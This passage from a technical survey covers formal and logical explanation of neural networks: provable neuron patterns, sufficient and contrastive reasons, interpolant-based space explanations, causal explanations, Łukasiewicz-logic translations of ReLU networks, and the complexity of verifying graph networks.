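The gain may be smaller than it appears in the table. For the same δ, the 2022 paper reported that the statistical pattern covered 79% of the test images of a 0 and 84% of those of a 1, while the 2024 paper gives 72% and 70%. Coarsen's patterns cover almost 99% for both digits, which is still well above the 2022 figures. On a small network that diagnoses breast cancer, Coarsen reduced one pattern from 102 neurons to 31 and raised its coverage of the test data from 81% to 95%.

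Geng and colleagues also estimate that the region for the digit 0 became 10⁸ times as large. This is a modest change in a space with 784 dimensions, because widening the range of every pixel by 2.4% would have the same effect.

A minimal pattern is not necessarily the smallest possible. Coarsen may find a different pattern if it goes through the neurons in a different order. It also keeps a neuron if Marabou returns no answer within five minutes, so it might free more neurons with a longer time limit.

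None of this yet works for large image classifiers. For VGG-19, Geng and colleagues estimated patterns over 8,192 neurons but could not verify them. The patterns did reject every adversarial example in a test with 100 per image. However, the attacks were designed only to change the label, so the test does not show what happens if an attacker also tries to reproduce the pattern.

### What a proved pattern does not guarantee

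A pattern can guarantee a prediction that is wrong. After the bird network has trained on {bird} to the fixed point, the pattern "bird on" guarantees that flies is active. The proof is correct, but the network now represents penguins as flying. Gopinath and colleagues give a similar example from MNIST, in which the network misclassified an image of a 1 as a 2. They derived a pattern from this image and used it to produce a range of new images with the same wrong label. A developer can use such images to find the cause of the error, but the pattern would be useless as a definition of the digit 2.

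Checking patterns against labelled images can reveal some of these errors. Geng and colleagues show test images that follow the pattern of a digit other than their label, and argue that in several cases the human label is wrong. We can settle such cases by looking at the images, but not from the proof, which covers only the label that the network gives. We also can't use one pattern to compare two networks, because it refers to the neurons of a particular network and may lose its meaning if that network is trained further.

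Some of the proofs hold only for inputs that both follow the pattern and lie close to a reference image. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Geng and colleagues took seven images with known adversarial examples. With δ = 0.9, they proved the combined property for six of the seven at a distance of 0.012 and for three at 0.12. Each proof excluded only one wrong class. The network still misclassifies the adversarial examples, but they fall outside the pattern, so the property does not apply to them. The proof is useful if a program checks the pattern whenever the network runs and treats any input that does not follow it as having no guarantee.

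The 2024 paper treats this combined property as a specification too. Its coverage figures count every test image that follows a pattern. If the proof also requires the image to be near a reference, some of the counted images may not have a guaranteed label.

A pattern offers an explanation by identifying neurons that are together sufficient for a prediction. This is more than a correlation, but a person can learn very little from a list of 480 neurons. Geng and colleagues leave the interpretation of individual neurons to future work. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) attempts it for a network that recognizes emotions in text, by linking neurons to keywords in certain positions. Some of the links are plausible, such as "terrorism" after the subject for anger. Others are hard to interpret, such as the fragment "ly" at the start of a text for joy, or "is" after the subject for sadness. So even a rule with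 a single neuron and a single word may not give a reason that a person would recognize.

### Specifications from older algorithms

*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) takes specifications from outside the network. In computer systems, neural networks often replace hand-written algorithms that engineers have tested and used for years. The program SpecTRA uses these older algorithms as references and collects records of their decisions. It divides the possible inputs into small boxes and keeps those where every reference has made enough decisions and some outputs never occur. It then groups nearby boxes into larger ones. In each larger box, the network must choose an output that the references chose there.

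One of SpecTRA's test cases is Pensieve, a network that chooses among six levels of video quality during streaming. SpecTRA produced 30 specifications from two older algorithms. Under one specification, the network must choose one of the two lowest levels if the buffer holds only four to five seconds of video and the last three downloads were slow. An engineer can judge whether this rule is sensible, which is hardly possible with a pattern of hidden neurons. The rule also applies to any network that does the same job.

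Chaudhary and colleagues checked the specifications with α,β-CROWN, allowing ten minutes for each:

| Version of Pensieve | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| medium | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| big | 1 | 28 | 1 |

Some of the failures look like real faults. A separate search for extreme outputs found an input with a nearly empty buffer and a slow last download. For this input, the big version chose the highest quality, at the risk of interrupting the video, while one of the older algorithms chose the lowest.

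However, a violation is not always a fault, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe their specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements. One of the two reference algorithms violated them in 13% of the recorded test situations to which they applied. The big version of Pensieve violated them in only 2%, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 28 of the 30 specifications. A single violation anywhere in a box counts as a counterexample, even at an input that may never occur in practice.

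## What counts as a logical explanation of why a neuron became active?

A logical explanation of an activation identifies the part of the input that accounts for it. Researchers mainly use two definitions. A sufficient reason is a minimal part of the input that guarantees the result, whatever values the rest of the input takes. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of input features that can alter the result when changed. Unlike the patterns of hidden neurons in the previous section, both reasons refer to inputs, whose meaning people usually know.

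### Reasons in the bird network

Suppose that nobody switches on any neurons from outside except bird and penguin. There are then four possible inputs:

| Input | wings | flies |
|---|---|---|
| none | off | off |
| {bird} | on | on |
| {penguin} | off | off |
| {bird, penguin} | on | off |

The input {bird} activates the wings neuron, and so does the only other input with bird on, so the sufficient reason for wings is just "bird on". For flies, it is "bird on and penguin off", the pattern that guaranteed flies would be active in the previous section.

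On the input {penguin}, flies is off for two separate sufficient reasons. It is off on every input with penguin on, and also on every input with bird off. *Slice and Explain* (2026), which calls sufficient reasons "abductive explanations", notes that an input can have several of them.

| Result | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| wings on, given {bird} | bird on | change bird |
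| flies on, given {bird} | bird on and penguin off | change bird, or change penguin |
| flies off, given {penguin} | bird off, or penguin on | change both bird and penguin |

The two kinds of reason determine each other. A set of features fixes the result exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive reason. If it contained none of the features in some contrastive reason, we could alter the result by changing only features outside the set. Conversely, if the set does not fix the result, changing some features outside it alters the result, and those features include a contrastive reason that has no feature in the set.

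The first row of the table corresponds to the strict conditional from bird to wings. The second row includes the condition "penguin off", which is unstated in the defeasible conditional bird ⇒ flies.

### Finding a reason by deletion

The following algorithm finds one sufficient reason:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature and ask a verifier whether any input that agrees with the remaining fixed features gives a different result.
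3. If such an input exists, fix the feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
4. Do the same for each of the other features.

To explain why flies is off on {penguin}, we might free bird first. Flies stays off whether or not bird is on, because penguin is still on, so we leave bird free. If we then free penguin as well, the verifier finds the input {bird}, which activates flies. So we fix penguin again and get the reason "penguin on". If we had freed penguin first, we would have got the reason "bird off" instead.

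This example also shows why we can't test each feature separately and then free all those that pass. Each feature passes when freed alone, but freeing both allows flies to become active.

The algorithm works in the same way for graded inputs. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, use a small network as an example. It has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

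h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

The network predicts class 1 if h₁ ≥ 4h₂, and class 2 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so it predicts class 1. One sufficient reason is x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, since h₂ is then 0 for every allowed value of x₂. Any two of the three values are enough, but no single value is, so the algorithm always keeps the last two features it tests.

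Deletion needs one call to the verifier per feature, or 784 calls for an MNIST image. A binary search over groups of features reduces this to roughly k log₂ m calls, where m is the number of features and k is the size of the largest reason. That is about 200 calls if reasons have at most 20 pixels. But if they have more than 200 pixels, the estimate exceeds 1,900 calls, which is more than deletion needs.

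Reasons of that size do occur. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, tested VeriX+, a program that uses binary search and the verifier Marabou. They compared it with their own method, which first computes a limit on how much each feature can contribute to changing the class. If the limits for a group of features are too small to change the class even when added together, the method frees the whole group at once. VeriX+ then tests the features that remain. These are the average results:

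| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 280 features, 14 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 160 features, 57 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| traffic signs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| traffic signs, small convolutional network | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 138 s |

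The reasons in the table guarantee the prediction only when the free features change by at most 0.05 for MNIST or 0.01 for traffic signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a weaker guarantee than the definition suggests, because larger changes to a free pixel might still alter the prediction.

Most of these networks are tiny. Boumazouza and colleagues also ran their method on ResNet-2B, a compact residual network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Fast bounds can fail to show that a feature is irrelevant, so a reason found with them alone may include unnecessary features.

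Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder than finding a minimal one. It means deciding whether there is a set of features of a given size that fixes the result for every choice of values for the other features. Backdoor detection also combines "there is" with "for every". A hardness proof for sufficient sets of a given size in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) translates a problem about propositional formulas into a network.

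### Explaining a hidden neuron

These definitions apply unchanged to hidden neurons such as wings. In a larger network, we again delete everything after the neuron and treat "this neuron is active" as the result. Boumazouza and colleagues define sufficient reasons for any property of a network's output, so their definition covers the shortened network too.

In the three-input example, h₁ is active on (1, 1, 3). Either x₁ = 1 or x₃ = 3 is a sufficient reason, because each makes the total positive by itself. Any two of the three input values are enough to keep the other hidden neuron, h₂, inactive.

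For an active neuron in the first hidden layer, we can find a smallest sufficient reason without a verifier. We calculate how far each feature could lower the neuron's total, then free features in order, starting with the smallest of these amounts, as long as the total is guaranteed to stay positive. For h₁, the total is 5, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ could lower it by 2, 0 and 3. We can free x₂ and x₁, which leaves a total of at least 3, but freeing x₃ as well could bring it down to 0. So the reason is x₃ = 3. In later layers, the inputs no longer contribute separately to the total, and finding a reason is as hard as it is for an output.

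Published work mostly explains final predictions. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) comes close to explaining a hidden neuron in a toy example. Fixing two of the three features at 1 keeps the total at one hidden neuron between 3 and 5, so the neuron must stay active. The paper uses this only as a step towards explaining the output. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) lists analysing hidden layers as future work.

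### Space explanations

A sufficient reason fixes some features at exact values, so it cannot express a relation between features. Labbaf and colleagues therefore allow any formula about the inputs, as long as the network assigns the class in question to every input that satisfies it. They call such a formula a space explanation.

In the three-input network, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 is a space explanation for class 1. Since x₂ is at most 4, this formula ensures that h₂ is off. The formula covers exactly half of the possible inputs, including (1, 1, 3), while the sufficient reason x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 covers only the inputs on one line.

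To find such formulas, Labbaf and colleagues start with two statements that contradict each other:

- A: the input is (1, 1, 3)
- B: every input value lies between 0 and 4, and the network does not predict class 1.

A Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only the variables they share, which here are the inputs. Since it follows from A, it is true of the original input. Since it contradicts B, every allowed input that satisfies it gets class 1. A solver can extract an interpolant from its proof that A and B are incompatible. In the example, B requires h₂ to be active, so x₁ + x₃ must be less than x₂ and therefore less than 4. But A implies that x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, which is the interpolant.

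This takes one call to the solver, however many features there are. Labbaf and colleagues compared it with deletion on a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical features, using one hidden layer of 50 neurons. They also tested a method that gives features ranges instead of exact values. The averages per patient were:

| Method | Solver calls | Time | Conditions in the explanation | Features free to vary |
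|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 13 | 0.08 s | 8 | 38% |
| Ranges | 40 | 0.53 s | 9 | 79% |
| Space explanation | 1 | 0.04 s | 51 | 100% |

A space explanation is more general but much longer. Simplifying it as far as possible reduced the 51 conditions to about six, but took eight seconds. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, this simplification did not finish within the time limit, and one way of extracting interpolants produced formulas averaging 67,331 conditions.

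In later tests, the original method also failed to finish on any network with more than four hidden layers. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, address this by fixing hidden neurons in the states they have on the original input, which leaves the solver fewer cases to consider. To keep the explanation correct for the original network, they add the condition that the input must put the fixed neurons in these states. They tested networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons each, although some runs on the deeper ones timed out.

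On networks with one to four layers trained on heart-attack data, every explanation computed with all neurons fixed contained the corresponding explanation computed with none fixed. One would expect the extra conditions to make the explanations narrower. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalizes more easily when the constraints describe a single convex region.

The formulas can take up megabytes, so people need some other way to read them. Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, treat an explanation as a convex region and look for its longest line segment. In one example from the heart-attack network, with both features rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the segment is

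cholesterol = 0.24 − 0.096 × age, for ages from 0.3 to 1.

The network's prediction stays the same along this line, with the other features held fixed. This explanation is short and provably correct, but it covers only the points on the line. If the region is nearly round, the direction of its longest segment means little, as Leopardi and colleagues found in four of their examples.

For images, they find which pixels must stay bright to guarantee the prediction by computing the point in the region closest to a completely black image. They also estimate the region's volume. Even the most general heart-attack explanations they measured covered only 0.35% of the input space on average. All inputs count equally toward this figure, including combinations of age, blood pressure and other features that no patient has.

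*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also describes regions of inputs, and answers "why not" questions by finding the nearest region where the network can predict the other class. To keep the descriptions short, it reports the smallest and largest value of each feature in a region. But these ranges can lose the relation between features. In the region x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, for example, both x₁ and x₃ range from 0 to 4, so the ranges exclude no inputs.

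### Causes when inputs depend on each other

So far, we have let the features vary independently, but in practice changing one feature often changes others. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, therefore use a causal model of the inputs. Every feature is on or off, and formulas specify how features depend on each other and on background factors. They then apply a definition of "actual cause" by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of features is an actual cause of a result if

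- the features have the values in question and the result occurs
- changing these features would change the result, possibly while we hold some other features at their actual values
- no smaller part of the set meets both conditions.

Suppose that switching on penguin in the bird network also switches on bird, because penguins are birds. The input is {bird, penguin}, and nothing else switches on bird. If we switch penguin off, bird goes off too, and flies stays off. But if we hold bird on, switching penguin off activates flies, so "penguin on" is an actual cause of flies being off. When features do not depend on each other, holding some of them fixed makes no difference, and the actual causes are the same as the contrastive reasons.

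Strobel and colleagues' main example is a network that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default. It gives one applicant a score of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. High expenses are one cause, because changing them lowers the score to 0.41. Negative cashflow is another, provided we prevent the change from also giving the applicant unsecured exposure. The only sufficient reason contains both features, so it doesn't make clear that changing either one can be enough to alter the result.

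The algorithm tests small sets of features first and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found. For each set, it decides which other features to hold fixed and which to let follow their formulas. It leaves these choices open at first, then uses branch and bound as verifiers do, but splits on how to treat a feature instead of on a neuron's state. It could also explain a hidden neuron, because it only needs a number whose bounds it can compute.

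Each feature can be part of the cause, held fixed, or set by its formula, so 28 features allow 3²⁸ combinations, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. On artificial problems with a network of 480 hidden neurons, the algorithm found all the minimal causes within 180 seconds in every run with up to 28 features. Trying every combination worked only up to 20 features. With 34 features, the algorithm timed out in every run. With ten features, increasing the number of hidden neurons from 96 to 8,160 had little effect on the running time.

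Strobel and colleagues also trained a network on data from SNAP, the US food assistance programme, to flag households whose benefits may contain errors. They based the causal model on the programme's regulations. For the eleven flagged households they examined, the median number of causes was 23 with the causal model and 50 when they treated the features as independent. According to the causal model, 14.9% of the causes found by assuming independence were spurious.

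### Are these reasons useful to people?

One objection is that there can be far too many reasons. Suppose a neuron has threshold 10 and receives a weight of 1 from each of 20 inputs, all of which are on. Any ten of them form a sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 reasons, and no input belongs to all of them. A more general formula, "at least ten of the inputs are on", covers every case. But neurons in trained networks can rarely be summarized so simply, as the formulas with thousands of conditions show.

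Reasons may also include unnecessary conditions that only rule out inputs that cannot occur. If the bird network never received penguins as input, "bird on" would be enough to explain why flies is active, without "penguin off". A causal model can exclude some impossible inputs, but someone has to supply the model, and mistakes in it lead to wrong causes. The share of spurious causes in the SNAP study depends on its causal model being right. Even with a causal model, a household given 23 causes may not learn much about why the network flagged it.

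Proving a reason also does not make it understandable. A list of 224 pixels is hardly more informative than the list of 480 neurons in the previous section. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) uses a weaker, statistical form of inference and reports explanations that are short, understandable and highly precise. But these explanations can still have exceptions, so the approach gives up the guarantee that is the main advantage of logical methods.

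Finally, these reasons describe which inputs lead to a result, but not how the network computes it. The reason for flies on {bird} is "bird on and penguin off", which does not include wings. If we removed wings and connected bird directly to flies with a weight of 1, the reason would be the same. To tell whether a network relies on an intermediate concept such as wings, we have to look at its hidden neurons and know what they represent.

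## Do the results extend to graded activations, graph networks and transformers?

The laws of Prop apply to neurons that are either on or off, but most networks in use have graded activations, and many process graphs or text instead of a fixed list of numbers. Logicians have extended the on/off theory to graded activations by treating an activation as a degree of truth. They have also translated some graph networks and transformers exactly into logic. These architectures accept inputs of any size, which makes claims about every input much harder, and sometimes impossible, to check.

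### Activation as a degree of membership

In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) uses fuzzy logic to describe ordinary trained networks with graded neurons. Each neuron stands for a concept, and its activation is the degree to which the input belongs to that concept. For example, if the neuron for "bird" has an activation of 0.8, the input is a bird to degree 0.8.

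The approach needs a finite set of recorded inputs, such as the training data. The typical birds are the inputs in this set with the highest activation of "bird". The degree of truth of "Typical birds fly" is the lowest activation of "flies" among those typical birds.

In the graded bird network from earlier, wings = b and flies = max(0, wings − p). If the recorded inputs are a robin with b = 1 and p = 0 and a penguin with b = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the robin is the only typical bird. It activates flies fully, so typical birds fly to degree 1. If the penguin had b = 1 instead, it would also be a typical bird. It would activate flies only to 0.1, so typical birds would fly only to degree 0.1.

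This differs from the conditional bird ⇒ flies, which concerns the single input where only bird is on, whether or not that input is recorded. In an on/off network, all inputs that activate bird do so equally, so they are all typical birds. "Typical birds fly" is therefore equivalent to the strict conditional restricted to the recorded inputs.

Checking such a claim takes only one run per recorded input, but the result is not guaranteed to hold for other inputs. The claim can also involve hidden neurons. Giordano and colleagues give an example from a well-known network that learned family relationships, in which a hidden neuron represents each person's age. They ask whether person 2 is normally old if person 1 is old and the relationship is "husband".

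### Which classical rules survive?

Giordano and colleagues report that this approach preserves most of the rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, depending on how one restates the rules and which functions combine the degrees. In one version, "and" takes the minimum of two degrees, "or" takes the maximum, and a conditional is accepted only if it is true to degree 1.

Cut and cautious monotonicity then hold. If typical birds have wings to degree 1, the typical birds and the typical winged birds are the same inputs. The rule Or also holds, although it fails for Prop. An input with the highest degree of "bird or bat" must have that degree as a bird or as a bat, so it is typical of one of them. But if "or" adds the degrees up to a maximum of 1, the rule can fail. An input that is a bird to degree 0.5 and a bat to degree 0.5 would be "bird or bat" to degree 1, even if other inputs are much more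 typical of each.

Reflexivity fails. For example, if no recorded input activates bird above 0.9, typical birds are birds only to degree 0.9. Transitivity holds, which is undesirable in a logic meant to allow exceptions. If typical penguins are birds to degree 1, they are also typical birds, so they must fly if typical birds do. Penguins can be an exception only if they are birds to a lower degree.

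In practice, a degree of 1 is often too much to ask. A common activation function, the sigmoid, has values strictly between 0 and 1, so no conclusion about a sigmoid neuron ever reaches degree 1. If we accept a lower degree, such as 0.7, cautious monotonicity can fail:

| Recorded input | bird | wings | flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The first input is the typical bird, and it has wings and flies, each to a degree of at least 0.7. But the typical winged bird is the second input, which hardly flies. Its minimum for "bird" and "has wings" is 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the first input.

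### Connections as weighted conditionals

So far, the logic only describes recorded behaviour. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, also turn the network itself into a set of rules. A connection from neuron j to neuron k with weight w becomes the conditional "typical k's are j's", with weight w. In the bird network, the connections into flies become

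- typical flying things have wings, with weight 1
- typical flying things are penguins, with weight −1.

The rules run from the receiving neuron to the sending one, opposite to the connections. We calculate how typical an input is as a flying thing by multiplying each rule's weight by the degree to which its conclusion is true and adding the results. This sum is the neuron's total input, apart from any bias.

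The rules describe the network correctly if this sum ranks the inputs in the same order as the neuron's activation does. Giordano and Theseider Dupré prove that it does if the activation function always increases and its values are above 0 and at most 1, as with the sigmoid. Threshold neurons do not meet this condition, because a neuron with threshold 1 has the same activation for a total of 1 as for a total of 2. The result extends to more activation functions under a weaker requirement.

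*An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) illustrates the ranking with two animals, Reddy and Opus. The rules for birds give a weight of 20 to flying and 50 each to having wings and having feathers. The rules for penguins give 100 to being a bird, −70 to flying and 50 to being black. Reddy is red, flies, and has wings and feathers. Opus has wings and feathers but does not fly, and is both a bird and black to degree 0.8.

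| | Reddy | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| as a bird | 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| as a penguin | 100 − 70 = 30 | 80 + 40 = 120 |

Reddy is therefore the more typical bird and Opus the more typical penguin.

Like Blutner's default rules, these conditionals only restate the weights, but they let us ask what follows from them for all inputs, including unrecorded ones. In 2021, Giordano and colleagues did not know whether any algorithm can always answer this question when the degrees may be arbitrary numbers.

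The 2022 paper avoids the difficulty by allowing only the degrees 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. It uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for solutions to a logic program. The method always gives the right answer for the rounded degrees, and its complexity is at most one level above NP and coNP, like that of detecting backdoors. As a proof of concept, Giordano and Theseider Dupré used it to check properties of trained feed-forward networks that Thrun and colleagues had studied. The answers apply to a network with rounded activations, so they may not hold exactly for the original network.

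### Formulas that do arithmetic

Łukasiewicz logic also uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1, but its formulas can compute exactly what a ReLU network computes. Its basic operators are:

| Formula | Value | Value if x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ¬x₁ | 1 − x₁ | 0.3 |
| x₁ ⊕ x₂ | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1 |
| x₁ ⊙ x₂ | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.3 |

If every value is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary "not", "or" and "and". We can define ⊙ from the other two as ¬(¬x₁ ⊕ ¬x₂). The part in brackets equals min(1, 2 − x₁ − x₂), and subtracting this from 1 gives max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

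Each two-place operator needs only one ReLU neuron. A neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes x₁ ⊙ x₂, and x₁ ⊕ x₂ equals 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). The NP-hardness proof for output reachability used this second expression, with three terms, to represent clauses.

In the graded bird network, the formula for flies is bird ⊙ ¬penguin. Its value is max(0, b + (1 − p) − 1) = max(0, b − p), which equals the neuron's activation. The formula is the graded counterpart of the sufficient reason "bird on and penguin off".

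McNaughton proved that such formulas compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions with integer coefficients whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. ReLU networks with integer weights and biases compute the same functions, provided their outputs stay between 0 and 1.

### Translating a ReLU network

*Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification* (Preto and Finger, 2026) summarizes a method that also handles fractional weights. It covers networks with ReLU neurons in the hidden layers and an output limited to the range from 0 to 1. To express a fraction, the method adds a variable and a condition that the variable must satisfy. For instance, Z ↔ ¬Z is fully true only when Z = ½, and Z ↔ ¬(Z ⊕ Z) only when Z = ⅓. The translation of a network therefore consists of a formula φ, whose value is the network's output, and a set of these conditions.

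The translation has two steps:

1. List all the linear pieces of the network's function, along with the region of inputs where each applies.
2. Turn this list into a formula and its conditions.

The second step takes polynomial time, but the list can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because each activation pattern can have its own linear function.

Output reachability then becomes a question about satisfiability, that is, whether some assignment of values makes a set of formulas fully true. The implication A → B has the value min(1, 1 − A + B), so it is fully true exactly when A is at most B. To ask whether flies can reach ½ in the graded bird network, we ask whether these two formulas can be fully true together:

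Z ↔ ¬Z and Z → (bird ⊙ ¬penguin).

They can, for instance when Z = ½, b = 1 and p = 0. To look for a bird that does not activate flies at all, we instead use the formulas bird and ¬(bird ⊙ ¬penguin), which are both fully true when b = p = 1.

Preto and Finger express robustness as a claim that a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The premises include two copies of the network's formula, limit how much their inputs may differ, and require the first copy to give a confident "yes", such as an output of at least 0.8. The conclusion is that the second copy outputs at least ½. If this follows, the network is robust on its whole range of inputs, not just near certain images.

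Satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic and output reachability are both NP-complete. But the difficulty of satisfiability is measured by the length of the formula, which may be exponentially longer than the description of the network because of the translation method. Since output reachability is in NP, every such question can be translated into Łukasiewicz satisfiability in polynomial time. Preto and Finger plan to develop a polynomial-time translation that follows the network's structure.

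### Different networks for the same function

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, show that two ReLU networks with integer weights compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when one network's formula can be turned into the other's using the axioms of that logic. The theorem requires outputs between 0 and 1 and a mild technical condition on the networks. With additional axioms, it also covers rational and real weights.

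The axioms correspond to different ways of altering a network:

- x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x changes the order of neurons within a layer.
- x ⊙ ¬x = 0 removes a part whose value is always 0.
- (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x, where both sides equal the larger of x and y, rearranges several layers at once.

In one of their examples, a network has the formula

(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)).

The parts ¬x ⊙ y and x ⊙ ¬y are the neurons max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y), which are never active together. Combining them with ⊙ and regrouping gives (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y), which is 0, so only the single neuron x ⊙ y remains.

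The original network has a hidden neuron that is active whenever y is greater than x, but the simplified network has no such neuron. Two networks can therefore compute the same function but activate different hidden neurons.

The theorem guarantees that a derivation exists, but not that it is short. Deciding whether a Łukasiewicz formula is always fully true is coNP-complete. If short derivations always existed, they would serve as certificates for this problem, and NP would equal coNP.

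### Graph networks and counting

Much of the work on newer architectures concerns expressiveness, meaning what a type of network can compute with suitable weights. For example, in an invited talk at FLOC's *Workshop on Logical Methods for Neural Network Analysis (LogicNN)* (2026), Martin Grohe presented a proof that recurrent graph networks can emulate every graph algorithm that respects a natural limitation of such networks. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but does not establish whether training will find them or which neurons a trained network activates.

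A graph network takes a graph as input, such as a social network whose nodes are people and whose edges are friendships. Every node starts with a label. In each layer, every node adds up messages from its neighbours, combines the sum with its own values and applies an activation function. The same weights apply at every node, so one graph network can process graphs of any size.

For graph networks with the truncated ReLU, min(1, max(0, x)), there is an exact counterpart in logic. Ghosh (2026), in *On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting*, describes a modal logic called K#, in which #p stands for the number of neighbours where p is true. The formula

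#violinist ≥ 3

is true of a person with at least three violinist friends, and #p ≥ #q + 2 compares two counts. For every graph network of this type, some formula is true at exactly the nodes that the network accepts. The operators K and ⟨K⟩ from earlier sections followed connections between neurons, whereas # follows edges in the input graph.

A single neuron can compute the example formula. Suppose every violinist sends the message 1, everyone else sends 0, and the neuron has a bias of −2. Its value is min(1, max(0, #violinist − 2)), which is 1 if at least three friends are violinists and 0 otherwise, so the neuron is active exactly when the formula is true.

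This correspondence applies to each trained network, not just to the architecture, although the formula may be too complicated to understand. Ghosh thinks a trained network is unlikely to recommend people exactly when they have three violinist friends, because "people worth recommending" is a vague concept and training is approximate. The paper therefore studies how often a claim holds among all graphs of a given size. For example, if edges have a direction and a node may be its own neighbour, there are 64 possible cases with two nodes, and 4 of them satisfy "p is true here, there is at least one neighbour, and p is false at every neighbour".

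If time may grow polynomially with n, counting the graphs with n nodes that satisfy a formula is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Sampling random graphs is quicker and gives an estimate. But the resulting percentages give all graphs equal weight, and real social networks are very different from random graphs.

### Verifying graph networks

The basic verification question for a graph network is whether it accepts at least one node in some graph. For some networks this is undecidable: no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Sälzer (2026) surveys what is known in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*. "Local" networks sum messages only from a node's neighbours, while "global" sums cover every node in the graph.

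| Graph network | Does it accept any node? |
|---|---|
| local sums, truncated ReLU, finitely many labels | PSPACE-complete |
| local and global sums in the same layer, truncated ReLU | undecidable |
| local sums, ordinary ReLU | undecidable |
| local sums, quantised | PSPACE-complete |
| local and global sums, quantised | NEXPTIME-complete |
| local sums, truncated ReLU, any rational labels, limited number of neighbours | NEXPTIME-complete |

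The corresponding question for feed-forward ReLU networks is NP-complete, and it is in NP because one can guess an activation pattern. The input to a graph network can have any number of nodes, each with its own activations, so the pattern's size may be unbounded.

The last row of the table is Sälzer's new result, which closes a gap between earlier bounds. GPT-6 Astra proposed the idea for the proof. The network checks whether a graph correctly describes a computation of 2ᵐ steps. Splitting the computation in half m times produces a tree. Each node's label stores the first and last state of its part of the computation, as fractions whose digits encode the machine's memory. Each node above the bottom level checks that two of its neighbours store its two halves and that the halves fit together. The nodes at the bottom check single steps. Any error reaches the root in m rounds.

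The problem is just as hard if each node can have at most three neighbours, because no node of the tree needs more. But the labels may need exponentially many digits, which ordinary computer arithmetic does not allow.

Limiting the number of nodes also makes the problem easier. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) shows that the question is then NP-complete for quantised networks with global sums, if time may grow polynomially with the limit. But in the paper's test with a general-purpose software verifier, running time rose dramatically even from one node to two.

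### Fibring

In *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories*, El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2025) aim to describe graph networks and transformer encoders in a single framework. A transformer encoder processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It works like a graph network in which every token is a neighbour of every other, but each label also includes the token's position, and an attention mechanism determines how much each neighbour counts.

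The framework is called fibring. In a fibred network, the activations of a parent network determine the weights and the input of a child network, whose output then replaces some of the parent's activations. Similarly, evaluating a formula in fibred modal logic can involve moving from one logical model to another.

El Harzli and colleagues show that a fibred network can reproduce what a graph network or transformer encoder computes for a given node of a given graph. They also give a formula that should be true exactly when the network accepts the node. Both results assume truncated ReLUs, labels made of zeros and ones, and hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring neighbours. They are also "non-uniform", because a different graph or a longer sequence needs a new formula.

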